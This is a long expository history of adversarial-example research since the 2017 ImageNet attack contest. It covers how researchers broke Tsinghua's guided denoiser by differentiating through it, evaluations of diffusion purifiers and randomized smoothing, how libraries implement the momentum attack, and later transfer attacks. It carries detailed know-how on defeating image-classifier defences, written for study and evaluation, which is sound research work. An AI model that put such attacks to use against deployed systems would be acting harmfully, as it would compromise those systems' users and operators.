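Athalye and Carlini published their result in April 2018, about six months after the contest closed. The guided denoiser was one of two defences accepted at CVPR that year whose authors claimed white-box robustness. Athalye and Carlini downloaded TSAIL's code and trained model, let each colour value change by at most 4, and ran ordinary projected gradient descent. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. When they targeted a random wrong label for each photograph, the classifier gave that label every time. Under the same limit, the logit-guided denoiser had kept 75.2% accuracy in the team's own "white-box" test.

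Researchers at DeepMind had got the same result in February with half the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first ran a test like Tsinghua's, computing adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser. Accuracy with the denoiser was 75% at a budget of 2. When they attacked the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to zero.

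### Attacking both networks at once

These attacks differed from the Tsinghua tests mainly in where the gradient came from. The Tsinghua team had computed it on the classifier f alone, while the critics computed it on the classifier with the denoiser D in front:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(x - D(x)),\, y\big) = \Big(I - \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}),\, y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = x - D(x)$$

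The last factor is the usual gradient, taken at the cleaned image x̂. The bracket contains the denoiser's derivatives, which describe how each value in the input affects each value in the cleaned image. Ordinary deep-learning software computes them automatically, because a U-net is a neural network. Training already computes gradients back as far as the U-net, so the attacker only has to continue the calculation to the input image.

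Nothing in the denoiser prevents this, since it has no random element and all its operations have usable derivatives. The other CVPR defence, pixel deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, and a gradient cannot pass through that swap. Athalye and Carlini got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which they did not need against the denoiser. BPDA runs the real operation forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

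The denoiser may even have helped the attacker. The budget limits the attacker's change to the input, but not the correction the denoiser then makes. Liao and colleagues had found that their guided denoiser often left an image further from the original than the attack had. An attacker who has the denoiser's gradient can presumably steer that correction, so that the image reaching the classifier differs from the original by more than the budget allows.

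Uesato and colleagues point out a precedent from 2014, when Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of an MNIST classifier. The autoencoder stopped attackers who did not know about it, but those who did could fool the combination more easily than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite the same work as the first use of a denoising autoencoder for defence.

Uesato and colleagues call the general problem obscurity. For an attack A, it is the gap between the error rate under the best possible attack and the error rate under A:

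$$\text{obscurity}(A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x', y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(x), y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the model mislabels the image and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. Uesato and colleagues measured the gap for five defensive ideas, each tested separately.

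| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 2 | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47% | 47% |

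Adversarial training was the only defence that held up. The denoiser had the largest gap and was the easiest to expose. For JPEG compression and PixelDefend, the researchers had to estimate the gradient by trying small random changes to the image, and for random resizing they had to average gradients over many randomly resized versions.

Neither group reports attacking the full contest entry, which averaged four classifiers, each with a denoiser. But that entry is also differentiable throughout, so the same method should work on it with roughly four times the computation.

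### What the Tsinghua team had claimed

In their abstract, Liao and colleagues write that the denoiser makes a classifier "more robust to either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks". They define a white-box attack as one computed on the target model, which they take to be the classifier without the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that such attackers are "oblivious" to the denoiser, borrowing the term from earlier work by Carlini and David Wagner. Under the usual definition, the model includes the denoiser, so the team had run no white-box test.

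Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had described this very weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it. Many earlier defences had already withstood it, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Athalye and Carlini added that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is running and lack only its parameters.

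Liao and colleagues on the Tsinghua team argue that white-box attacks are less likely in real systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. The contest's organisers took a similar view, but its attackers, unlike the oblivious ones in the paper, knew they would face defences.

The critics Carlini and Athalye, with colleagues, later argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attack paper must test a defence under its stated conditions. A demonstration outside those conditions can be valuable, but it is "not a break of the defense". By this standard, the 0% result refutes the abstract's claim about white-box attacks as most readers would understand it, but not the narrower claim in the footnote. It also does not affect the contest result. Uesato and colleagues accept this, and count the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against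 black-box attackers.

Of those two methods, the denoiser did better against most of the transferred examples in the team's tests, but white-box iterative attacks break both. The team also found that the denoiser protected other classifiers and worked on unfamiliar categories of object, but these tests used only attacks designed without taking the denoiser into account.

Carlini and colleagues judge black-box security by Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which a system must stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The Tsinghua team's denoisers have been released, so they are no longer secret. A defender could train a new one on modest hardware, since the team needed only six graphics processors, but preventing extraction is harder. An attacker who can send images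 to the system can use its replies to label a training set, train a surrogate model on that set and craft attacks against the surrogate.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine later defences against this approach and other black-box attacks, using small images. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. The guided denoiser was not among them, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect that keeping a denoiser's parameters private would be enough to protect it. The contest allowed no queries, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

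### Tests by attackers who know the defence

Two of the contest's three organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, co-wrote the 2019 guidance with Carlini and six others. They wrote that "an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is of very limited utility", a severe judgement on the kind of attack their contest had collected. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who has studied it.

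Under the guidance, defenders should state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. They should then try to break the defence themselves, assuming that the attacker understands it completely. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them to older defences. The reasoning is that a defence may survive many attacks only because the attacks weren't ingenious enough, and a single successful one would refute the claim that it is robust.

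Researchers took up the advice quickly, with disappointing results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, although nearly all had been tested in this way. Defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Three of the thirteen were by TSAIL's Tianyu Pang and co-authors.

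One lesson they list is to attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing, whenever it is differentiable from end to end. Athalye and Carlini had attacked the denoiser this way. Two years later, defenders were still leaving parts of their own systems out of the attack, and the lesson was relevant to seven of the thirteen cases.

### Denoising with a guarantee

One way out of this cycle is to prove that no attack within a certain size can succeed. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) does this with a denoiser. It cites the guided denoiser as one of several earlier heuristic defences that attackers soon broke.

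Their method builds on randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(\mathcal{D}(x + \delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here 𝒟 returns a cleaned image and σ sets the strength of the noise. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change to the input with an L2 norm below R can alter the answer:

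$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10% give an R of 0.32. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with very high probability.

An ordinary classifier performs poorly with noise this strong, which typically changes a colour value by about 64 on the 0–255 scale, so the denoiser is meant to remove it. The defender adds the noise and knows its distribution, so this denoiser, unlike TSAIL's, does not have to recognise an attacker's pattern. The proof covers every change within the radius, so even knowing every parameter does not help an attacker there.

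The next table gives the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is the share of photographs that the system classifies correctly with an answer it can guarantee up to the given radius.

| Method | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained with other classifiers | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained with this classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% |
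| Classifier itself trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |

The guarantee holds only for small changes. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every colour value by 4, the smallest limit in the contest, produces a change with an L2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times the radius in the first column. Retraining the classifier works much better, so the denoiser is most useful to someone who cannot retrain it. Salman and colleagues demonstrated this use on commercial image-labelling services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

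Their training method is close to the class-label-guided version of TSAIL's 2017 denoiser. They keep the classifier fixed and train the denoiser so that the classifier gives the cleaned image the same label as the original. They describe the classifier as providing "high-level guidance", but they compare this objective to other work on stable training, so it is unclear whether they took it from the Tsinghua paper. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained this way gave better guarantees than denoisers trained to restore the pixels. The Tsinghua team's main idea about training therefore worked in a setting where no attack can overturn the result.

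Later versions do not need the special training. In 2022, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), researchers proposed using a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Running it over many steps is slow, and the errors from each step accumulate.

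### Purification with diffusion models

Other researchers used diffusion models without asking for a guarantee. The best-known method is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first adds noise to the suspect image x_a, then runs the diffusion model backwards to recover a clean picture:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

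The time t* sets the amount of noise, and α falls as t* rises. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the object in the picture, so t* has to be a compromise.

This defence also denoises images, but on a different principle from TSAIL's. The diffusion model is trained on ordinary pictures, without adversarial examples or a classifier to guide it. Nie and colleagues trace their approach to earlier defences based on generative models, including PixelDefend, and do not cite the guided denoiser, so there is no sign that they built on it directly.

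Xiaolin Hu, a member of the 2017 team, is the corresponding author of *ADBM* (2024). *ADBM* partly returns to TSAIL's approach by training the diffusion model to map noisy adversarial images to clean ones. It first sets up a reliable adaptive test, then reports better robustness than DiffPure under that test.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Nie and colleagues first reported 70.6% accuracy for DiffPure under adaptive attack, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. They had tried to attack the whole system, as the new guidance required. But computing a gradient through hundreds of denoising steps normally takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation.

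*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the result depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) then split the calculation into segments to save memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient by storing the image after each step and recalculating the rest when needed. The table shows how much the gradient method matters for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

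| How the attacker computed the gradient | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, as tested by Du and colleagues | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method, as reported by Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| *DiffAttack*, rescored by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradient, Du and colleagues | 42.8% |

BPDA does so badly here because it usually treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this roughly true of JPEG compression and simple filters, but diffusion models alter even clean images considerably.

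The scores also depend partly on chance, because DiffPure draws new random numbers each time and sometimes mislabels an image by bad luck. *DiffAttack* originally reported 46.9%, but the figure rose to 61.6% when Du and colleagues ran each saved image through the defence 50 times.

On ImageNet at a budget of 4, attacking with the exact gradient cut DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from the reported 40.9% to 22%. Nie and colleagues had listed an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 37.9%. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet photographs, and the samples differ between the studies, but DiffPure now appears clearly behind adversarial training on both datasets.

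Still, 22% is better than the guided denoiser's 0% at the same budget. Much of the difference probably comes from randomness. In tests by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they took the randomness out of the backward process. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these defences mostly evade the attacker's best direction and cannot remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image.

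Attacks that aren't held to the usual limit on pixel changes can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested one called DiffBreak, which makes smooth, gradual changes that look like natural variation in a picture. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, although the new defence that *TARO* proposes did better.

Adaptive tests are now routine for new purifiers, but the best ones take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports using about 2,000 GPU-hours on an attack in which a U-net imitated a diffusion purifier. A simpler purifier had only nine steps, so the attack could use the exact gradient, and the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1% on 64 images. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purifier, still relies on an approximate gradient that runs the backward process in fewer, longer steps.

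Even with exact gradients, an attack that stops too soon can make a purifier look more robust than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images, and differentiates through every denoising step. When the attack on 20 shop pages continued to 180 steps, one purifier lost a further 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost a further 15.

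## The momentum attack in Western software libraries

The Tsinghua team hoped that other researchers would use the momentum attack as a benchmark for testing models and defences. The contest's rules made TSAIL's two winning programs public, but the programs used a fixed list of ImageNet networks and settings chosen for the contest. A software library makes an attack much easier to reuse, because the user can run it on any model with a line or two of code.

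### CleverHans

CleverHans, an open-source library with several developers from Google Brain, included the attack by June 2018, about eight months after the contest closed. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) call it the "momentum iterative method", or MIM, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which they first issued in 2016 and revised as the library grew. They write that the basic iterative method with momentum, applied to an ensemble of models, won both attack tracks.

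The libraries' developers shared the contest organisers' worry that a weak attack can make a model look robust. Results are also easier to compare if everyone uses the same code.

Yinpeng Dong is one of the report's 26 authors. It lists his affiliation as National Tsing Hua University, in Taiwan, but he was at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His inclusion suggests that he contributed code, most likely for this attack, but the report doesn't credit attacks to individual programmers. Many of his co-authors already knew the contest well. Kurakin and Goodfellow had organised it, Cihang Xie had come second in the defence track, and Carlini and Uesato had each helped to break the guided denoiser. These connections probably helped get the attack into the library so quickly.

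CleverHans adopted only part of the winning method. Its attacks work on a single model, whereas TSAIL's success depended more on its choice of surrogates than on momentum. CleverHans' *attacks module* includes a wrapper that turns any function into a model, so a user could attack a function that averages the logits of several networks. But they would have to choose the networks and their weights, which was most of the work in the contest.

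The report does not cover the guided denoiser. Papernot and colleagues describe only one defence, adversarial training, and write that "all defenses currently proposed modify the learning algorithm used to train the model". This was wrong by June 2018, since TSAIL's denoiser and the random resizing and padding by Xie, one of the report's authors, leave the classifier unchanged. The sentence may be left over from an earlier edition.

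Anyone who wanted the denoiser could get it from TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise* release, as Athalye and Carlini did when they broke it in April 2018. It is also less suited to a library than the attack, which is a short loop that runs on any classifier with usable gradients. The denoiser is a large network trained for photographs of a certain size and a particular kind of noise. After the break, library maintainers could hardly recommend it as protection, and researchers have mostly used it as a target for transfer attacks.

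### IBM's toolbox and its military funding

IBM launched its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in April 2018, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch. ART added the momentum attack in 2022, four years after CleverHans did. The release notes for version 1.11.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *ART 1.11.0*, list the addition.

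The same version added optional momentum to the PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). According to the documentation, momentum is off unless the user sets a decay factor. ART's PGD also starts from the original image by default, not from a random point, so with the decay factor set it is in principle much the same attack as MI-FGSM.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for some of the work on ART. The PyPI page for *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.11*, the version that added momentum, has an acknowledgement that the material is "partially based upon work supported by" a DARPA contract. The contract number, HR001120C0013, points to 2020, about two years after IBM launched the library, so DARPA did not start ART. The acknowledgement covers the whole library and does not link the money to any one attack. CleverHans had military support too,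 since Papernot and colleagues thank the US Army Research Laboratory for sponsoring their research. Both American libraries include the attack from a Chinese university, but neither acknowledgement shows that the military asked for it.

### Different defaults

Two Chinese libraries also include the attack. ARES comes from Tsinghua's own machine-learning group, and MindArmour is a security library for MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework. The table compares their default settings with those of CleverHans and Torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework. All sizes are on the 0–255 scale. The last column shows the furthest a colour value could move over all the steps if it were not clipped, divided by the budget.

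| Version | Budget | Step size | Steps | Possible movement ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' main tests | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| CleverHans | 76.5 | 15.3 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Torchattacks | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| ARES | 4 | 1 | 20 | 5.0 |
| MindArmour | 76.5 | 25.5 | 5 | 1.7 |

All four libraries set the decay factor μ to 1, as the team did, but none keeps the rule that the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps. A colour value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ten steps in the original attack, five in CleverHans, four in Torchattacks and ARES, and three in MindArmour. The libraries therefore have to clip the result to stay within the budget, which was unnecessary in the original. Once a value has reached its limit, later steps can change it only if its running sum switches sign.

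The budgets differ even more. CleverHans and MindArmour set theirs to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common choice for the handwritten digits of MNIST. This is nearly five times the contest's maximum and plainly visible on a photograph. CleverHans also uses 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, so the setting follows the library's conventions, not the Tsinghua paper.

A result reported for "MIM with default settings" could therefore have used a budget of 4 or 76.5. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to state the library's version and every setting they used, which is essential for this attack.

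In *BlackboxBench*, which kept the step size fixed, MI-FGSM transferred best after ten steps and less well with more. The 20 steps in ARES may suit an attack on a known model, but they are probably too many for a transfer attack with steps of this size.

### Dividing by the sum, the mean or the maximum

The libraries also normalise the gradient differently. The original attack and ARES divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, while Torchattacks divides it by their mean. With the usual sign step, both methods give the same image.

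If an image has N colour values, the mean is the sum divided by N, so dividing by the mean makes every normalised gradient N times as large. Both running sums start at zero. If the Torchattacks sum g′ is N times the original sum g before a step, it is still N times as large afterwards:

$$g'_{t+1} = \mu\, g'_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_1 / N} = N\Big(\mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_1}\Big) = N\, g_{t+1}$$

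Multiplying by a positive number does not change any signs, so at every iteration both versions take the same step and compute the next gradient at the same image.

The gradient's scale would matter for TSAIL's targeted entry, which rounds the running sum of gradients to whole numbers. An image at Inception v3's input size has 268,203 colour values, so dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values would leave a typical value of a few millionths, and rounding would turn nearly all of the values into zero. TSAIL divided by the standard deviation instead, which keeps typical values near 1. Torchattacks, ARES and MindArmour all use the plain sign step, even for targeted attacks, so they do not reproduce the entry that won the targeted track.

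MindArmour's default does change the attack. According to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*, it normalises by the "inf" norm, which is the largest absolute value in the gradient. The ratio between the largest value and the sum varies from one gradient to the next, so this choice alters how much each gradient counts. Suppose an image has three pixels and the first two gradients are (3, 4, 0) and (−1, 1, 1). With μ = 1, the first pixel's running sum develops as follows:

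| Gradient divided by | After step 1 | After step 2 | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.43 | 0.10 | up |
| Mean of absolute values | 1.29 | 0.29 | up |
| Largest absolute value | 0.75 | −0.25 | down |

Dividing by the largest value gives more weight to a gradient whose entries are all of similar size, like the second one here, and less to a gradient with a few very large entries. MindArmour users can select the original normalisation, but they have to know that the default is different.

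Another small difference could affect results. ARES adds a tiny number to the sum before dividing by it, while Torchattacks adds nothing to the mean. If a classifier is so confident that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, Torchattacks divides zero by zero. The undefined result stays in the running sum and spoils every later step, so the attack fails on that image and the classifier may look more robust than it is.

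ARES also extends the attack to object detectors, which locate several objects in one picture. It adds up the detector's losses and follows their gradient in the usual way. An option limits the attack to trying to make objects disappear.

### White-box tests and AutoAttack

Library users typically want to test the robustness of a model they already have, so the test is white-box. Even the Tsinghua group's documentation for ARES calls the momentum attack a "white-box iterative constraint-based method". But the advantage of momentum is that the adversarial examples transfer better to other models. Plain I-FGSM already succeeds almost every time against an undefended model whose parameters the attacker knows.

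Defended models are harder to test, because an attack with a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a weak defence look strong. To avoid this, most standard white-box benchmarks since 2020 have used AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed to work without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. One of the four needs no gradients, so a defence cannot succeed merely by masking its gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The fixed procedure makes results comparable, but a defence with unusual components still needs an attack designed for it.

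Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. MindArmour includes a version of it. In the code from MindSpore, the step starts at twice the budget, and the first progress check comes after 22% of the run. If the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step and returns to the best image so far.

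APGD also has a momentum term:

$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + \alpha_t\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big\}$$

Here z is the image that an ordinary PGD step would give. APGD moves three quarters of the way towards z and adds a quarter of the previous movement. It therefore carries over the image's last change rather than a sum of gradients, as MI-FGSM does. Apart from clipping, the influence of each APGD step shrinks by a factor of four with every further step. In MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the first gradient has the same weight in the sum as the last.

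MindArmour's developers credit APGD to Croce and Hein and the momentum attack to Dong and colleagues, and do not connect the two methods. APGD's momentum term is mathematically closer to Polyak's heavy ball method, which also adds a fraction of the previous step, than to the Tsinghua attack. The wide use of AutoAttack is therefore not evidence that people use the Tsinghua attack.

### Inclusion and use

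Many libraries include the attack, but some acquired it indirectly. SecML, another security library, offers CleverHans's attacks through a wrapper, and MomentumIterativeMethod is one of those attacks.

Download figures are not much more informative. By June 2026, people and automated systems had downloaded ART about 1.9 million times, including nearly 28,000 in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. More than two thirds of the latest quarter's downloads were of versions newer than 1.11.0, so most recent users have received the momentum attack. But they received dozens of other attacks with it, and many downloads came from test systems that reinstall the library every time a programmer changes code.

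A bug report is better evidence of how closely people have examined ART's version. In *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, eliegoudout (2024) warned that the attack might be "only BIM", or plain I-FGSM. ART's code relies on a function overwriting the stored running sum, and this did not appear to work with TensorFlow, one of the frameworks the library supports. If the new sum is lost, every step starts from zero and the attack has no momentum. eliegoudout suggested testing the attack with a different decay factor. This should reveal the fault, because the factor has no effect without a stored sum.

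NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, which covers a later version, lists a change by the same contributor to how PGD handles different norms, but no fix for the momentum.

Someone attacking an undefended model directly would be unlikely to notice this fault, since I-FGSM works just as well there. In a transfer attack, the fault could greatly reduce the success rate, since momentum had more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate for most pairs of models in the Tsinghua team's tests. Yet nobody reported the fault until April 2024, roughly two years after ART had added the attack, so probably few people were using ART's version on TensorFlow for transfer attacks, the use that had made the method famous.

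## Transfer attacks built on momentum since 2018

Since the contest, researchers have used the momentum attack as a baseline for new attacks and as a component of them. They have also used it to test defences. Mahmood and colleagues, for example, ran it as one of six attacks on surrogate models trained with a defence's outputs.

Its best-known successors keep the running sum and the sign step and change only the gradient that goes into the sum. If dₜ stands for that gradient, they share the form

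$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t\rVert_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

In the original attack, dₜ is the surrogate's gradient at the current image, ∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y).

### Four changes to the gradient

Input diversity, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018, computes the gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image:

$$d_t = \nabla_x J\big(T(x^*_t;\, p),\, y\big)$$

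T applies the random resizing and padding from Xie's own runner-up defence with probability p, and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. The idea comes from data augmentation, which reduces overfitting by training a network on varied versions of each picture. Sangxia Huang had also used random distortions in the contest, but averaged over several at each step. Input diversity draws only one, so a step still needs one gradient per surrogate.

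At a budget of 15, plain I-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 14.8% of images. Input diversity alone raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, which supports the authors' view that the two methods reduce overfitting in different ways.

Dong, Pang and colleagues at Tsinghua introduced translation-invariant attacks in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). They compared heat maps of the image regions on which networks base their decisions, and found that ordinary networks relied on similar regions but defended networks relied on different ones. They therefore wanted a perturbation that would still work if the picture moved by a few pixels.

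Done directly, this is expensive. Covering every shift of up to 7 pixels in each direction would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to a slightly shifted picture, so the team assumed that its gradient would be almost the same as well. The attacker can then compute one gradient, shift copies of it and add them up with weights, which amounts to a convolution with a small matrix W:

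$$d_t = W * \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)$$

The team blurred the gradient with a 15 × 15 matrix of Gaussian weights, which are largest in the middle. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this raised the momentum attack's success rate against the guided denoiser from 6.9% to 25.7%. With four ordinary surrogates, the rate rose from 38.6% to 73.3%. Adding input diversity raised it further, to 82.6%.

The blur may matter more than the invariance to shifts. TSAIL had not trained its denoisers on smooth perturbations, and the fifth-placed non-targeted attack of 2017 had smoothed its gradients without appealing to translation invariance. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks of CAAD 2018, based their targeted entry on TSAIL's 2017 solution. They found that blurring the gradient raised the attack's success rate against the denoiser from 0% to 62.9%, an effect they called "not well-understood".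 Their non-targeted entry instead used a trained generator, as Preferred Networks had in 2017.

The third change, Nesterov lookahead, takes its name from a refinement of momentum that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, compute the gradient at a point further along the direction of the running sum:

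$$d_t = \nabla_x J\big(x^*_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t,\; y\big)$$

If the sum of past gradients would move the image to a bad point, the attacker can use the gradient at that point to correct the step before taking it. The same paper introduced scale invariance, which averages the gradient over five copies of the image with its pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Taken literally, the lookahead formula has almost no effect. Each normalised gradient has absolute values that add up to 1, spread over 268,203 colour values, so even after nine steps the entries of the accumulated gradient average at most 9/268,203 in size. With a step size of 1.6, the lookahead moves the average colour value by at most 0.00005 on the 0–255 scale. The attack would be practically identical to plain momentum, yet published tests show a clear difference, so the programs used in them presumably divide the gradient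 by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum. The choice between sum and mean has no effect in the original attack, but here the lookahead is negligible unless the mean is used.

The fourth change samples the area around the image. In variance tuning, which Wang and He (2021) introduced in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, the attacker adds a correction v to each gradient:

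$$d_t = \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(x^*_t + r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)$$

Each rᵢ is random noise of up to 1.5 times the budget, and n is 20. The term v is the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself, so it is not a variance in the statistical sense, despite its name. If the attacker computed v at the current image, dₜ would be the neighbourhood's average gradient. The published version uses v from the previous step, so dₜ only approximates that average.

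Wang and He tested momentum, lookahead and variance tuning on Inception v3 under the settings of the 2017 paper:

| Attack | Inception v4 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 43.6% | 6.2% |
| With lookahead | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| With variance tuning | 71.7% | 17.5% |
| With both | 76.5% | 18.8% |

Lookahead alone helped only against the ordinary network. Variance tuning helped against both, but it needs 21 gradients per step instead of one. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead averages the gradient over 11 points along the direction of the previous gradient. This attack fooled Inception v4 on 72.7% of images with about half the computation of variance tuning.

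### Xie's rerun of the contest

Xie and colleagues also tested input diversity in their rerun of TSAIL's winning ensemble against the three best defences and three public networks.

| Target | Momentum | Input diversity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's denoiser | 14.9% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Xie's random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas's defence | 46.6% | 48.0% | 64.4% |
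| Three public networks, average | 97.1% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Average of all six targets | 66.4% | 68.1% | 73.0% |

The combined attack had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the winning entry. Half of this average comes from white-box attacks, because the three public networks were all among the surrogates, and white-box success was already near its ceiling. On the three defences alone, the average rose much more, from 35.7% to 51.4%.

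Part of that gain is circular, because the attack used the same random resizing as Xie's defence, and the network inside that defence was one of the surrogates. Thomas's defence, which includes compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, is a better test, and the attack's success against it still rose by almost 18 points.

Adding momentum to input diversity lowered the success rate against the denoiser. The size of the overall lead is also uncertain. The winning entry officially scored 64.2% on the same six targets, 2.2 points less than in Xie's rerun. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the random choice of budgets. If they are right, chance alone can shift the average by a third of the lead they report.

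### The contest as a standard test

The contest left behind 1,000 development images with true and target labels, and open code for the leading defences. Dong, Pang and colleagues used both in 2019. Lin and colleagues; Wang and He; and Wang, Lin and colleagues all chose their own photographs from ImageNet but attacked the contest's top three defences. Wang, Ge and colleagues still used the contest's images and the guided denoiser in their large 2026 benchmark.

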